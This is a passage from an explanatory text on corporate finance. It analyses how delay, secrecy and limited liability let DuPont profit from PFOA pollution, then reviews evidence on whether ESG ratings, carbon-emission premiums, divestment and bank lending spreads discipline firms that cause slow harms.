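DuPont also worked to keep its odds of being held liable low. When its scientists asked for money in 1991 to study the effects of PFOA exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued." One of the company's lawyers held workshops on how to avoid leaving a paper trail about the chemical. In 1994 the company numbered the copies of a sensitive memo so that it could collect and shred them. It also used several names for PFOA in its reports to regulators, which made the reports harder to connect.

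The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 made this easier by exempting chemicals already in use from testing unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk. The companies held most of that evidence, and a firm had less to report if it avoided looking for proof.

None of this shows that the managers worked through the deterrence condition. The memo from the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that PFOA was not a health hazard at low, long-term exposures, so some managers may have expected little harm and few lawsuits. Shapira and Zingales reply that company insiders called PFOA their "number one legal issue," but date the phrase to the 1980s in one passage and the early 1990s in another. The calculation still shows that ignoring the neighbors was probably profitable.

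It also shows how much the benefit to shareholders of not building the incinerator depended on secrecy. If the chance of detection was 6%, they could expect to pay about $6 million in 1984 dollars, and they were almost $13 million better off without the incinerator. If the facts had been public and payment certain, an incinerator that prevented all the claims would have saved them about $78 million. Disclosure could therefore have made the incinerator profitable. But if only a few investors had learned the secret and kept it, they would have wanted DuPont to do what it did.

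### Why the managers escaped the consequences

Delay protects managers even more than it protects shareholders. By the time a company pays a settlement 33 years after a decision, the people who made that decision have usually left. DuPont's directors and executives in 1984 held stock options or could receive bonuses tied to earnings, so an incinerator would have cost them money immediately.

Shapira and Zingales traced the careers of all 29 members of DuPont's 1984 board. By 2003, when the press began to cover PFOA seriously, 19 had died or retired. The press did not connect any of the other ten with the pollution. Of the executives who had sent or received the internal documents, it mentioned only the chief medical officer, whose department the business side had overruled. An obituary of Richard Heckert, who ran DuPont from 1986 to 1989, praised his environmental record.

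Managers whom the authorities hold responsible for accounting fraud usually lose their jobs. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation*, followed 2,206 of them through 788 federal enforcement actions between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs. About 28% faced criminal charges or penalties, and prison sentences averaged 4.3 years. Managers were more likely to lose their jobs when the fraud had cost shareholders more.

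The comparison exaggerates the difference, because these were people the authorities had already caught and named. Penalties may also have become lighter since then. CPA Practice Advisor says changing enforcement priorities eased the consequences of misreporting after 2003. But the contrast with DuPont is still large, and timing explains much of it. Accounting fraud usually comes out within a few years, while the people who signed the accounts are still in their jobs. Shareholders are also victims of the fraud, so they have a reason to want those people removed.

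### Damage beyond what a firm can pay

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose the money they put into a company but no more. Once the company's debts exceed its assets, any further damage it does costs them nothing. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after the legal term for someone too poor to pay a court judgment.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who could cause an accident costing $100,000. That person will treat it exactly like an accident costing $30,000. More generally, suppose that spending x on care reduces the probability of an accident to p(x). Society does best when the firm minimizes the cost of care plus the expected damage:

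x + p(x)D.

But a firm that has to pay for any accident it causes, and whose assets A are less than D, will minimize

x + p(x)A.

It therefore takes too little care, and if its assets are small enough it takes none.

The $80 billion company in the earlier examples might have a 10% chance of causing $200 billion of damage. A redesign costing $10 billion would remove the danger and save victims an expected $20 billion. Shareholders can lose only $80 billion, so the redesign would save them an expected $8 billion, which is less than it costs, and they are better off without it. If scientists doubled their estimate of the damage to $400 billion, the share price should not move, because $200 billion of damage would already wipe out the shareholders.

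Shavell finds that the problem is less severe when a firm is liable only if it was careless. Proper care then eliminates the firm's liability instead of just making it less likely, so the firm may take proper care even if its assets are somewhat smaller than the possible damage. But a court has to establish what proper care would have been, which is hard when the firm holds most of the evidence.

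The asbestos producer Johns-Manville caused more damage than it could pay for. It filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, facing about 16,500 lawsuits and an expected bill of around $2 billion, with a net worth of about $1.1 billion. A trust for the victims took over the claims in 1988 and soon ran short of money. In 1995 it began paying 10% of what each claim was worth. People who held shares in 1982 lost most of their investment, but earlier shareholders who had collected dividends for decades and sold in time kept their gains.

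A healthy company can create the same problem on a smaller scale by putting a dangerous business into a subsidiary with few assets. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Until then, some lower courts had given parents weaker protection, so the ruling changed the law in only some parts of the country. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) compared subsidiaries of the newly protected parents with other subsidiaries before and after the ruling. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% where protection had become stronger, apparently because firms spent less on reducing pollution, not because they produced more. The increase came mainly from subsidiaries in weaker financial health, as Shavell's model would predict.

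In a 2018 draft, Akey and Appel reported abnormal returns of more than 1% for the parent companies most exposed to the ruling. Investors raised the value of companies that would have to pay for less of their pollution, and pollution then increased.

In 2015 DuPont spun off the business that had handled PFOA as a new company, Chemours. If the law had let DuPont leave the liability with Chemours, victims could have collected no more than Chemours was worth. Shapira and Zingales do not claim that shedding the liability was the main purpose of the spin-off, though they note that DuPont then referred reporters' questions to Chemours.

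DuPont still had to pay after the separation. After a legal dispute, DuPont (2021) announced an agreement to share PFAS costs with Chemours and Corteva, which now owns the original DuPont business. Chemours pays 50% of the New Jersey settlement, today's DuPont 35.5% and Corteva 14.5%. Because the company and its successors could afford the payments, delay explains DuPont's incentives in 1984 much better than limited liability does.

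### Interest on delayed damages

Charging interest from the time of the harm would make delay less profitable. Courts can already award prejudgment interest, which compensates victims for the wait between when they could first bring a claim and the judgment. According to Shapira and Zingales, most states cap this interest, and most courts award simple rather than compound interest.

| Interest at 9.8% | Payment in 2017 | Value in 1984 |
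|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $4.6 million |
| Simple | $423 million | $19 million |
| Compound | $2.19 billion | $100 million |

Charging compound interest on damages at the discount rate cancels the company's benefit from delay. Shapira and Zingales propose using the company's borrowing rate, because a victim who waits for compensation is in effect lending the company money.

This remedy would help most with the years that companies spend fighting claims. It would help less with the time before anyone can sue, because interest starts only when a victim has a claim. Most large cases also end in settlements, where interest matters only as a threat in negotiations. Interest also does nothing to reduce secrecy. Even if DuPont had expected to pay the full $369 million of health costs if caught, with no savings from delay, the incinerator would still have been unprofitable at any detection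 probability below about 5%.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

Paying employees to report hidden harms would make detection more likely and make polluters pay sooner. Many people inside DuPont knew about PFOA, but the company was one of the few large employers in the area. One employee later said, "I wasn't about to go against the paycheck that supported my family." Shapira and Zingales propose giving whistleblowers a share of what polluters pay, as US law already does for fraud against the government. They believe someone at DuPont would have come forward for tens of millions of dollars.

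The best evidence for this is that employees expose a larger share of frauds in health care, where they can often claim such rewards. But a false bill is easier to prove than harm from a slow poison. DuPont's most obvious violation was its failure to report what it knew, which cost the company $16.5 million. A 15% reward would have been about $2.5 million, perhaps enough to make up for a lost career but far from tens of millions. Rewards might also encourage companies to tell fewer employees about a danger, or to avoid studying it.

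### Larger fines and the motive to conceal

Doubling the fine, L, halves the break-even probability, but it also doubles what a company gains by hiding the evidence. Suppose a company can reduce the chance of detection from 20% to 5% by shredding documents and canceling studies. With a $100 million fine, this reduces the expected payment by $15 million. With a $200 million fine, it reduces the expected payment by $30 million, to $10 million. If concealment costs less than $8.8 million, then concealment plus the expected $10 million payment is cheaper than an $18.8 million incinerator.

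A large enough fine would still make the incinerator the better choice for the company, but with a 5% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $376 million in 1984 dollars, or about $8.2 billion if the company paid in 2017. Many firms could be unable to pay that much, and Shapira and Zingales warned in 2017 that such fines might bankrupt the few companies that regulators catch and weaken political support for environmental protection.

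Courts are also unlikely to set fines by this formula. Judges and juries tend to look at how rich a company is instead of how likely it was to escape detection. At one PFOA trial, the plaintiffs' only expert witness on the size of the punishment spoke mainly about how much money DuPont made per minute.

Courts can reduce the gains from concealment more directly. When Bilott discovered that DuPont's leading PFOA toxicologist had destroyed evidence, the judge ruled that the jury could assume the missing documents would have hurt DuPont's case. A company that expects such a ruling has less reason to destroy records, but the ruling can't replace the results of studies the company never ran.

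## Whether ESG ratings and expected returns reflect slow risks

DuPont kept its water tests secret, but many slow risks are public. Companies report their carbon emissions, and investors can buy an ESG rating, a commercial score of how a firm handles environmental, social and governance risks. If investors use this information, risky firms should have lower share prices, and that discount should affect their later returns. Researchers have found a clear discount for tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies. Any discount for carbon emissions is small, and economists disagree about whether it exists. Investors seem to underreact to firms with repeated scandals. The discounts are probably too small to change how most companies behave.

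### Three ways a slow risk can lower the price

Suppose the $80 billion company stops growing and pays its shareholders $6.4 billion a year forever. At a discount rate of 8%, it is worth $6.4 billion/0.08, or $80 billion. Investors who learn of a slow risk can react in three ways.

Investors may expect a slow risk to lower a company's profits. If they think it will cost the company an average of 6% of its profits, the share price falls by 6%. The shares then earn a normal 8% a year on average, because the lower price already accounts for the cost.

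Investors may require a higher return for bearing the risk. If the discount rate rises from 8% to 8.5%, the company is worth $6.4 billion/0.085, or $75.3 billion, which is also about 6% less. But anyone who buys at the new price can expect to earn 8.5% a year. Investors should require this extra return only for a risk they cannot reduce by holding many stocks, such as a carbon tax that would hit hundreds of companies at once. A lawsuit against one company hardly affects a broad portfolio, so it should lower the share price only by lowering expected profits.

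Some investors may refuse to hold a company's shares because they disapprove of the company. Other investors then have to hold more of the shares than they would otherwise choose, and they will do so only at a lower price, which again means higher returns. To tell whether the higher returns come from this refusal or are a reward for risk, researchers have to look at who owns the shares.

| What investors do | Share price today | Average abnormal return afterwards |
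|---|---|---|
| Expect lower profits | Falls | Zero |
| Require a higher return for the risk | Falls | Positive |
| Refuse to hold the shares | Falls | Positive, with fewer disapproving owners |
| Overlook a cost the firm will bear | Does not change | Negative when the cost appears |

These predictions depend on when returns are measured. In the year the discount rate rises from 8% to 8.5%, shareholders receive their usual 8% but lose 6% on the price, for a total return of about 2%. A researcher who studied only that year would find poor returns and might conclude that investors had overlooked the risk, when they had just begun to price it. The extra half a percentage point a year would take about thirteen years to make up for the fall.

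An extra return of half a percentage point is also very hard to detect. If the abnormal return on a portfolio of such shares has a standard deviation of 5% a year, a researcher would need about 400 years of data to distinguish the extra half point from zero. Studies of carbon emissions cover about twenty years at most.

### Tobacco, alcohol and gambling

The US Surgeon General's committee concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so investors have known about the main harm of tobacco for decades. Hong and Kacperczyk (2009), in *The price of sin*, compared US tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies with similar companies in related industries between 1965 and 2006. The "sin stocks" earned an abnormal return of 0.26% a month, or about 3% a year. They were also 15% to 20% cheaper, relative to measures such as the book value of their assets, than other shares with similar characteristics.

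Ownership patterns suggest that some investors' refusal to hold sin stocks was part of the reason. Institutions held about 23% of the typical sin stock, compared with 28% of similar companies. The gap came from pension funds, universities and other institutions that answer to the public. Mutual funds and independent advisers, a category that includes hedge funds, did not hold less. If institutions had avoided these shares because they were bad investments, the funds that care most about returns should have avoided them too.

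Tobacco companies also faced lawsuits that might have ruined them, until they settled with US state governments in the late 1990s. Investors may have required a higher return for that risk, or the companies may have been lucky to escape with an affordable settlement. Hong and Kacperczyk repeated the test without tobacco, and the abnormal return fell only slightly, to about 2.5% a year. They found a similar figure in Canada and seven European markets, though it was significant only at the 10% level. They concede that gambling companies may also have had unexpectedly good news. But sin stocks kept outperforming in the decade to 2018, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

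Investors therefore paid less for shares in companies that sold harmful products, but the discount did not necessarily reflect how much harm the products did. A brewer and a cigarette maker could trade at the same discount if investors disapproved of them equally, even though cigarettes are far more deadly. Anyone willing to own the shares also benefited from the discount, because each dollar bought a larger claim on the profits.

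### The dispute over carbon emissions

Carbon emissions allow a more precise test because researchers can rank thousands of companies by how much they emit. The main financial risk is that governments will tax or restrict emissions, or that cleaner technology will make the heaviest emitters uncompetitive.

*Do Investors Care about Carbon Risk?* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2019) studied US-listed companies from 2005 to 2017 and found that those with higher emissions earned higher returns. The table shows how much higher the yearly return was when emissions, or their growth over the year, were one standard deviation higher.

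| Emissions counted | Higher level | Faster growth |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own operations (scope 1) | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| Producing the energy it buys (scope 2) | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| Its suppliers and other indirect sources (scope 3) | 4.0% | 3.8% |

Bolton and Kacperczyk concluded that investors were demanding higher returns for bearing carbon risk. Investors' refusal to hold high-emission companies did not explain the higher returns well. Institutions avoided companies with high emissions intensity, meaning emissions per dollar of sales, but those companies did not earn higher returns. Institutions also avoided them only in a few conspicuous industries, such as oil and gas. *Global Pricing of Carbon-Transition Risk* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2022) extended the work to 14,400 firms in 77 countries and again found higher returns at firms with higher emissions.

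The most damaging criticism concerns the source of the emissions data. When a company does not report its emissions, data vendors estimate them, typically by multiplying its sales by its industry's average emissions per dollar of sales. Suppose the average is 100 tons per million dollars, and a company's sales unexpectedly rise from $1 billion to $1.2 billion. Its share price rises on the good news, and its estimated emissions rise from 100,000 to 120,000 tons. A study that compares returns and emissions in the same year will find that higher emissions go with higher returns, even if no investor considered carbon.

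In *Are carbon emissions associated with stock returns?*, Aswani, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023) defended their earlier finding that the premium came from the vendors' estimates. According to a summary of that research published by PRI, a UN-backed network of investors, they studied 2,729 US firms and found no link between returns and the emissions that firms themselves reported. They also argued for using emissions intensity. Bolton and Kacperczyk replied that total emissions are the right measure because regulators are likely to target the largest emitters. That is a reasonable view of the risk, but total emissions are still a flawed measure because they rise automatically with sales.

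Zhang (2024), in *Carbon Returns across the Globe*, found that emissions data typically reach investors 10 months after the financial year ends in the United States and 12 months after elsewhere. Zhang therefore ranked firms by emissions intensity using only figures that investors could have seen at the time. From 2009 to 2021, the stocks of US companies with high scope 1 intensity returned 0.39% a month less than those of companies with low intensity. An investor who bought the high-intensity stocks and shorted the low-intensity ones would have lost more than half the money. Worldwide, the difference in returns was not statistically significant.

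Poor returns for heavy emitters could mean that investors had overlooked the risk and were now losing money as a result. Zhang argues that concern about climate change grew faster than investors had expected, which pushed these share prices down. If so, the losses would be a one-time fall as investors started to price the risk.

In *Does the Carbon Premium Reflect Risk or Outperformance?*, Atilgan, Demirtas and colleagues (2024) tested whether the carbon premium, the higher returns on high emitters' shares, is a reward for risk or a result of unexpectedly high profits. A reward for risk should build up fairly steadily through the year, whereas surprise profits should raise share prices when companies announce their earnings. They found that 30% to 50% of the premium came in the three days around each quarterly announcement, or about 12 of the year's 250 trading days. High emitters also beat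 analysts' forecasts. Atilgan and colleagues infer that markets had not fully priced carbon risk, possibly because polluters save money by not cutting emissions while society bears the damage.

That explanation would fit the evidence from DuPont, but the test may have the same data problem. It compares each year's earnings surprise with the same year's emissions, and a company with surprisingly high sales tends to have both higher profits and higher estimated emissions. Atilgan and colleagues found no link between earnings surprises and emissions when they used only company-disclosed figures.

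### The carbon premium after 2025

More recent work has weakened the case for a premium on total emissions. In a 2026 paper discussed in Quantpedia's *The Illusion of the Carbon Premium*, Markwat, Hanauer and Swinkels reproduced Bolton and Kacperczyk's result, but the premium disappeared when they repeated the test with only the data available to investors at the time.

A small premium on emissions intensity may still exist. Crosignani, Osambela and Pritsker (2025), in *Understanding the Pricing of Carbon Emissions*, point out that when a company's intensity rises, its share price should fall at once because investors start to require a higher return. Comparing returns and intensity in the same year mixes that fall with the higher return that follows, which can hide a real premium. They instead related each year's return to the previous year's intensity, using data on 3,125 US firms from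 2002 to 2023. Companies with higher intensity had higher returns, mainly after the Paris climate agreement of 2015.

The result depends on leaving out electric power companies, which have by far the highest emission intensities. When Crosignani and colleagues included them, the premium was close to zero. They argue that a single linear relationship cannot describe both power companies and software companies. That is plausible, but a carbon premium that nearly disappears when the heaviest emitters are included is weak evidence that markets punish emissions.

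The premium was also very small, at no more than 0.1 percentage points a year in about 80% of the yearly observations and no more than 0.5 points in about 90%. An extra 0.1 points would lower the value of the $80 billion company by about $1 billion, or 1.2%.

The premium's apparent rise after the Paris agreement may be partly a coincidence. Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Brown*, show that it largely reflects the oil crash of 2014 to 2016, which affected energy companies far more than other heavy emitters. However, Markwat and his co-authors compared companies within the same sector, which should remove most of the effect of oil prices. They still found that the cost of capital (the return a company must offer investors) rose for heavy emitters relative to light ones after the agreement, then leveled off from 2019.

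Most of these studies may also be measuring the wrong exposure. A carmaker emits little itself but buys a lot of steel, so a carbon tax could hurt it through its suppliers. In *The Network Origins of the Carbon Risk Premium*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate that such indirect links account for about 85% of the premium.

Even researchers who find a premium generally find that it is small compared with the damage. *Reflections on CoC through Lasse's Beautiful Framework* (Kacperczyk, 2025) discusses estimates that convert the higher cost of capital into a price per ton of carbon dioxide. Investors in effect charge polluters up to about $10 a ton, with $4 as one central estimate, while the damage to society is about $43 a ton. Kacperczyk, who co-wrote the studies that started the debate, calls the $4 figure "serious but highly conditional."

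### Toxic emissions

Investors may care more about toxic pollution, because courts and regulators already make companies pay for it. In *The Pollution Premium*, Hsu, Li and Tsou (2023) compared US companies in the same industry with high and low toxic emissions relative to their size. The high polluters' stocks returned 4.42 percentage points more a year, and neither known risk factors nor investors' preferences explained the difference.

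Hsu and colleagues attribute the gap in returns to the risk that the government will switch to a much stricter environmental policy. Such a switch would reduce the profits of many polluters at once, so investors could not avoid the loss by spreading their money across several of them. Hsu and colleagues measure this risk by the growth in penalties from environmental lawsuits, and this measure helped to explain the gap.

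If they are right, share prices fall substantially to reflect a slow risk from harm to outsiders. Requiring an extra 4.42% return a year would cut the value of a company with steady profits by about a third. A discount that large is hard to reconcile with the evidence that pollution scandals usually cost shareholders little more than the legal bill. Polluters could also have earned high returns because investors underestimated how much money the companies would save by polluting. DuPont's shareholders gained in this way for two decades, although investors could not have known about its PFOA emissions.

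### A public list that investors undervalued

Investors can also overlook good news about things that are hard to measure. In *Does the Stock Market Fully Value Intangibles?*, Edmans studied companies on a public list, the "100 Best Companies to Work For in America." From 1984 to 2009, a portfolio of these companies earned an abnormal return of 3.5% a year and outperformed other companies in the same industries by 2.1% a year.

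Profits may explain why some companies treat their staff well, but they should not explain the abnormal returns that followed, because investors already knew about those profits when the list came out. The listed companies also later beat analysts' earnings forecasts, as we would expect if investors had underestimated the value of satisfied employees.

*Employee Satisfaction and Long-Run Stock Returns, 1984–2020* (Boustanifar and Kang, 2022) extends the test by eleven years and finds an abnormal return of 2% to 2.7% a year, with no downward trend, even though markets often correct a mispricing once researchers publicize it. *Employee Satisfaction, Labor Market Flexibility, and Stock Returns Around The World* covers similar lists in 14 countries. It finds abnormal returns where firms can hire and fire freely, as in the United States and Britain, but not in countries with stricter labor laws,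 such as Germany. There the law already guarantees workers decent treatment, so a firm may gain less by offering more.

Employee satisfaction affects a company's profits within a few years, and the published list of companies with satisfied employees costs almost nothing to read. Investors still undervalued employee satisfaction for more than three decades. They are unlikely to do better at valuing a gradual loss of customers' trust, which no published list tracks.

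### What ESG ratings measure

Investors who do not want to research slow risks themselves often rely on ESG ratings. Most of these ratings aim to measure how much those risks threaten the company, not how much harm the company does. A bottling company that drains the wells of a dry region could earn a better score by securing its own water supply, even if its neighbors run out. Some raters also grade each company against others in its industry, so an oil company can score well by managing its risks better than other oil companies.

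Such a rating could still help investors, who care about the risk to the company, but the raters disagree about that risk too. According to MIT Sloan, an early version of research by Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found an average correlation of 0.61 between the scores of five agencies. Credit ratings from different agencies, by comparison, agree almost perfectly.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, traced the disagreement among six agencies to three causes:

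- Measurement accounts for 56%. One agency might judge how a company treats its staff by the number of people who quit, and another by the number of lawsuits.
- Scope accounts for 38%. One agency might count political lobbying and another leave it out.
- Weight accounts for 6%. Agencies that measure the same things can still disagree about which matter most.

Even if ESG rating agencies agreed on a standard list of topics, more than half of their disagreement would remain, because they would still measure those topics differently.

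The disagreement also makes it harder to test whether share prices reflect ESG risks. If two agencies measured the same thing with independent errors, a correlation of 0.61 would mean that errors made up 39% of the variation in each agency's scores. A study relating returns to one agency's scores would then understate the true relationship by 39%. A weak link between ratings and returns could mean that investors ignore ESG risks or that the ratings measure them badly.

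### Whether ratings predict incidents

ESG ratings contain some information about future trouble. Mirova's *Stock Price Reactions to ESG News* summarizes a study by George Serafeim and Aaron Yoon, who combined the scores of three agencies and compared them with later news about thousands of companies. Companies with higher scores later had more positive news and less negative news. The scores predicted news less well when the agencies disagreed.

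A company's record of breaking the law contains information that its ESG rating misses. *Do ESG Ratings and Violation Records Complement or Substitute Each Other?*, a thesis at Fordham University, finds that US companies with more past violations later get more negative news, even after allowing for their ratings. A rating agency that relies on company disclosures would have had little chance of detecting Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software, but regulators' records at least show which companies have already been caught.

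### Firms with repeated incidents

If one scandal makes another more likely, investors should lower their valuation of a company based on its whole record, not just the latest news. Finance researcher Simon Glossner tested this with data on incidents such as pollution, poor working conditions and anti-competitive behavior. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *ESG Incidents and Shareholder Value* (2021) reports that companies with many past incidents later had more, and that the incidents reduced their long-term value.

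Shares of the companies with the most incidents did badly, so their prices did not reflect the risk. LeCompte's *Poor Firm Management and Stock Returns* covers 2,848 US companies between 2007 and 2017. The third with the most incidents earned abnormal returns 3.5% a year lower than the third with the fewest. In Europe the gap was 2.5%.

The timing of the losses shows that investors had not anticipated weak earnings or new incidents. According to extracts in Quantpedia's *ESG Incidents and Shareholder Value*, about 1.4 percentage points of the yearly loss came when companies announced their earnings and another 0.7 points when new incidents became public, together three-fifths of the total. Analysts had forecast earnings that were too high for companies with bad records, which supports the view that investors made a mistake rather than just accepting lower returns for some reason the study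 failed to measure. The losses were larger at companies whose shareholders tended to hold shares for short periods.

Analysts do respond to such news, though apparently not enough. *ESG News, Future Cash Flows, and Firm Value*, published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that they cut their earnings forecasts by similar amounts for one, two and three years ahead. After other bad news, such as an executive's departure, they mostly cut the near-term forecasts. They make larger cuts when a company has had several incidents. All of these forecasts fall within the five years or so that investors seem to consider carefully, so they would not include a harm that takes fifteen years to reduce profits.

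Glossner's data cover only eleven years, including a financial crisis, but the result agrees with the studies of drought and employee satisfaction, in which investors also underreacted to public information that affected later profits. Carbon emissions differ because most of the damage falls on people who cannot make the company pay for it, so investors who ignore that damage may never lose money.

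### Whether a higher cost of capital changes conduct

Some investors hope to change companies by selling their shares, which is called divestment. If enough investors refuse to own a polluter, its cost of capital should rise, and some of its projects should become unprofitable. Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, argue that this effect is far too small to change how companies behave.

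Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2025) explains that it depends on three quantities: the share of capital that refuses dirty companies, the share of the market those companies make up, and the correlation between the returns on dirty and clean shares. A simplified version of the calculation assumes that all investors dislike risk equally and that dirty shares are as volatile as the whole market. The rise in the return that a dirty company has to offer is then

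m (1 − ρ²) w q / (1 − q).

Here m is the extra return investors require for holding shares instead of safe bonds, ρ is the correlation between the returns of dirty and clean shares, w is the dirty companies' share of the market and q is the share of capital that refuses them. The term 1 − ρ² is small because dirty and clean shares mostly rise and fall together. Investors who buy more dirty shares and fewer clean ones therefore take on little extra risk, so a small discount is enough to persuade them to do it.

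If m is 6%, ρ is 0.9, and both w and q are 10%, the required return rises by about 0.013 percentage points. The $80 billion company loses about $130 million in value, or 0.16%. Even if investors with half of all capital refused to hold its shares, the required return would rise by only 0.11 percentage points and the company's value would fall by 1.4%.

In the Stanford Graduate School of Business interview *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*, Berk put the actual effect of divestment on companies' cost of capital at less than 0.01 percentage points. Using an industry group's much higher estimate of how much money follows ESG criteria raised the figure to 0.08 points. Berk and van Binsbergen also found no detectable change in the cost of capital of companies that joined or left a leading index of socially responsible US companies. Hong and Kacperczyk cite an earlier study which found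 that the boycott of South Africa under apartheid had little visible effect on the value of companies with operations there.

These estimates conflict with the evidence on sin stocks, which earned 2% to 3% a year more than similar shares. Berk and van Binsbergen assume that other investors readily buy whatever the objectors sell, while Hong and Kacperczyk assume that too few do because money for such trades is limited. If real investors are slow to adjust their portfolios, divestment could raise the cost of capital by much more than the formula implies. But a gap of more than twentyfold suggests that much of the extra return on sin stocks came from something else, such as the risk of lawsuits.

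Raising a polluter's cost of capital could also make it pollute more. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2023) measured how companies' environmental impact changed with their financing costs. Heavy polluters became dirtier when financing became more expensive, while companies that were already clean barely improved when it became cheaper. The latest version of the paper (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) reaches the same conclusion.

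A higher discount rate gives managers a reason to care less about the distant future. A legal bill of $1 billion due in thirty years is worth $99 million today at 8% but only $87 million at 8.5%. Many companies apply their overall cost of capital to all their projects. If managers apply it to such a bill too, raising a company's cost of capital to discourage slow harms makes the future bill for those harms look smaller. Expensive finance also makes it harder to pay upfront for equipment that cuts pollution.

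Investors could avoid this problem by offering cheaper finance to polluters that improve. Hartzmark and Shue argue that investors mostly reward the wrong improvements, because they look at percentage cuts. By that measure, a company that halves its emissions from 4,000 tons improves far more than one that cuts 1% from a million tons, even though the first cuts only 2,000 tons and the second cuts 10,000.

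Kacperczyk is less pessimistic about the cost of capital, because a small penalty might weaken polluters' lobbying against a carbon tax, and the prospect of such a tax would make investors charge polluters more. Managers may also respond to what they believe their cost of capital to be. Crosignani and colleagues cite a study of companies' calls with investors, which found that green firms have perceived their own cost of capital as lower since 2016. But Kacperczyk says nobody knows how much a penalty of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points changes polluters' investment. A company can also sell its dirtiest plants to a private owner, which improves its record without reducing emissions.

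Berk and van Binsbergen recommend that concerned investors keep their shares and vote to change the company's policy. *Incident-Driven ESG Engagement* (Liang, Sun and Tham, 2026) uses the private records of a large European asset manager to study when investors press companies to change. The manager was much more likely to do so after a conspicuous incident, partly because the incident revealed weaknesses it had not known about and threatened its own reputation. It also approached the company's competitors, so one firm's scandal can expose similar problems elsewhere before they cause harm. But a slow harm may produce no incident for years, and until then investors have little reason to ask about it.

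## What lenders and insurers add to the discipline of shareholders

Lenders and insurers have more reason than shareholders to fear a rare disaster, because they gain nothing extra when a dangerous product sells well. Lenders charge higher interest rates to firms with false accounts, toxic waste or exposure to climate regulation, but the difference is usually less than one percentage point. They can also protect themselves without making the firm any less dangerous. Insurers have tended to undercharge at first for harms that emerge slowly, and then stop covering them.

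### The lender's side of the bet

Suppose the $80 billion company also owes lenders $20 billion, so that the whole business is worth $100 billion. Shareholders would get the entire gain if its value rose to $150 billion, and they would bear the entire loss from a $10 billion legal bill, since the company could still repay its lenders. Lenders lose money only if the company owes more than the business is worth. They could therefore ignore a case like DuPont's but not one like Johns-Manville's.

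In a disaster that large, lenders' losses keep growing after shareholders have nothing left to lose. In the earlier example, scientists raise their estimate of the damage from $200 billion to $400 billion, while its probability stays at 10%. If lenders and victims divided the value of the business in proportion to their claims, lenders would recover 45% of their money after $200 billion of damage and 24% after $400 billion. Their expected loss would rise from about $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion, so they would have a reason to react to the worse forecast even though shareholders would not.

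Lenders also dislike uncertainty that shareholders might welcome. Suppose a weaker company is worth $100 million and owes $80 million, and a proposed law will leave it worth either $140 million or $60 million, with equal probability. Shareholders, whose stake is now worth $20 million, will get $60 million or nothing, an average of $30 million. Lenders will get $80 million or $60 million, an average of $70 million, so they lose the $10 million that shareholders gain. *Climate Regulatory Risks and Corporate Bonds*, by Seltzer, Starks and Zhu, gives this as a reason to look for the effects of uncertain regulation in bond prices, since the uncertainty could raise or lower share prices.

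### What a credit spread pays for

The credit spread should at least cover what lenders expect to lose:

credit spread ≈ yearly probability of default × share of the loan lost in a default.

*The credit spread puzzle* (Amato and Remolona, 2003) uses the example of a bond with a 0.5% chance of default each year, where lenders would lose half their money in a default. The expected loss is 0.25% a year, or 25 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). If a newly discovered hazard raised the chance of default to 1.5%, the spread should widen by 50 basis points. For a company with $20 billion of debt, that would cost an extra $100 million a year once it had refinanced that debt.

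Actual spreads are much wider than this formula implies. Between 1997 and 2003, US corporate bonds rated BBB, near the bottom of the investment-grade range, had an average spread of 171 basis points when they had three to five years left to run, while expected losses were 20 basis points. Taxes and trading costs explain part of the gap. Amato and Remolona attribute much of the rest to the difficulty of spreading default risk, because no bond in a portfolio can gain enough to offset one that fails. A $3 million portfolio of 100 bonds like the one in their example has an expected loss of $7,500, but more than a 1% chance of losing $45,000.

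Lenders who charge this much for rare losses should be quick to penalize a firm that might cause a catastrophe. But the gap makes spreads hard to interpret. A rise of 50 basis points could come from a small increase in the chance of default and a large increase in what lenders charge for bearing that risk.

### Loans after false accounts

Lenders charge a firm substantially more after its accounts turn out to be wrong. Graham, Li and Qiu (2007), in *Corporate Misreporting and Bank Loan Contracting*, compared 1,568 bank loans that 237 US firms took out before correcting their accounts with 883 loans they took out afterwards. The average spread over the rate banks charged each other rose from 141 to 223 basis points. After controlling for the firm's finances, the type of loan and the state of the economy, they estimated that the restatement added about 65 basis points. The increase was almost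 50% larger in cases of fraud.

*The Dynamics of Borrower Reputation Following Financial Misreporting* found that misreporting firms paid more to borrow than similar firms for at least six years. The gap showed no sign of shrinking, even for firms that took several steps to repair their reputations.

An extra 65 basis points on $20 billion of debt costs $130 million a year. Over six years, at a discount rate of 8%, the present value is about $600 million, or 0.75% of the company's $80 billion share value. This cost is real but small compared with the share-price losses that follow serious fraud. It is also weak evidence of how lenders respond to harm to outsiders, because false accounts deceive the lenders themselves.

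Banks changed the terms of their loans as well as the price. The average loan shortened from 45 months to 35. Banks also imposed more conditions on borrowers and more often demanded collateral, meaning assets they could seize if the firm failed to pay. These terms can restrain a reckless firm, but they can also let a bank recover its money before trouble arrives.

### Loans to polluters

Chava (2012), in *Environmental Externalities and Cost of Capital*, studied harm to outsiders using 5,879 loans to US companies from 1992 to 2007. Firms that a rating agency had flagged for hazardous waste paid spreads 12% to 13% higher than other firms, or about 16 basis points on the average spread of 125. Firms flagged for heavy toxic emissions paid a similar penalty. Firms flagged for contributing to climate change paid about 15% more, but that difference almost vanished when Chava compared firms within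 the same industry.

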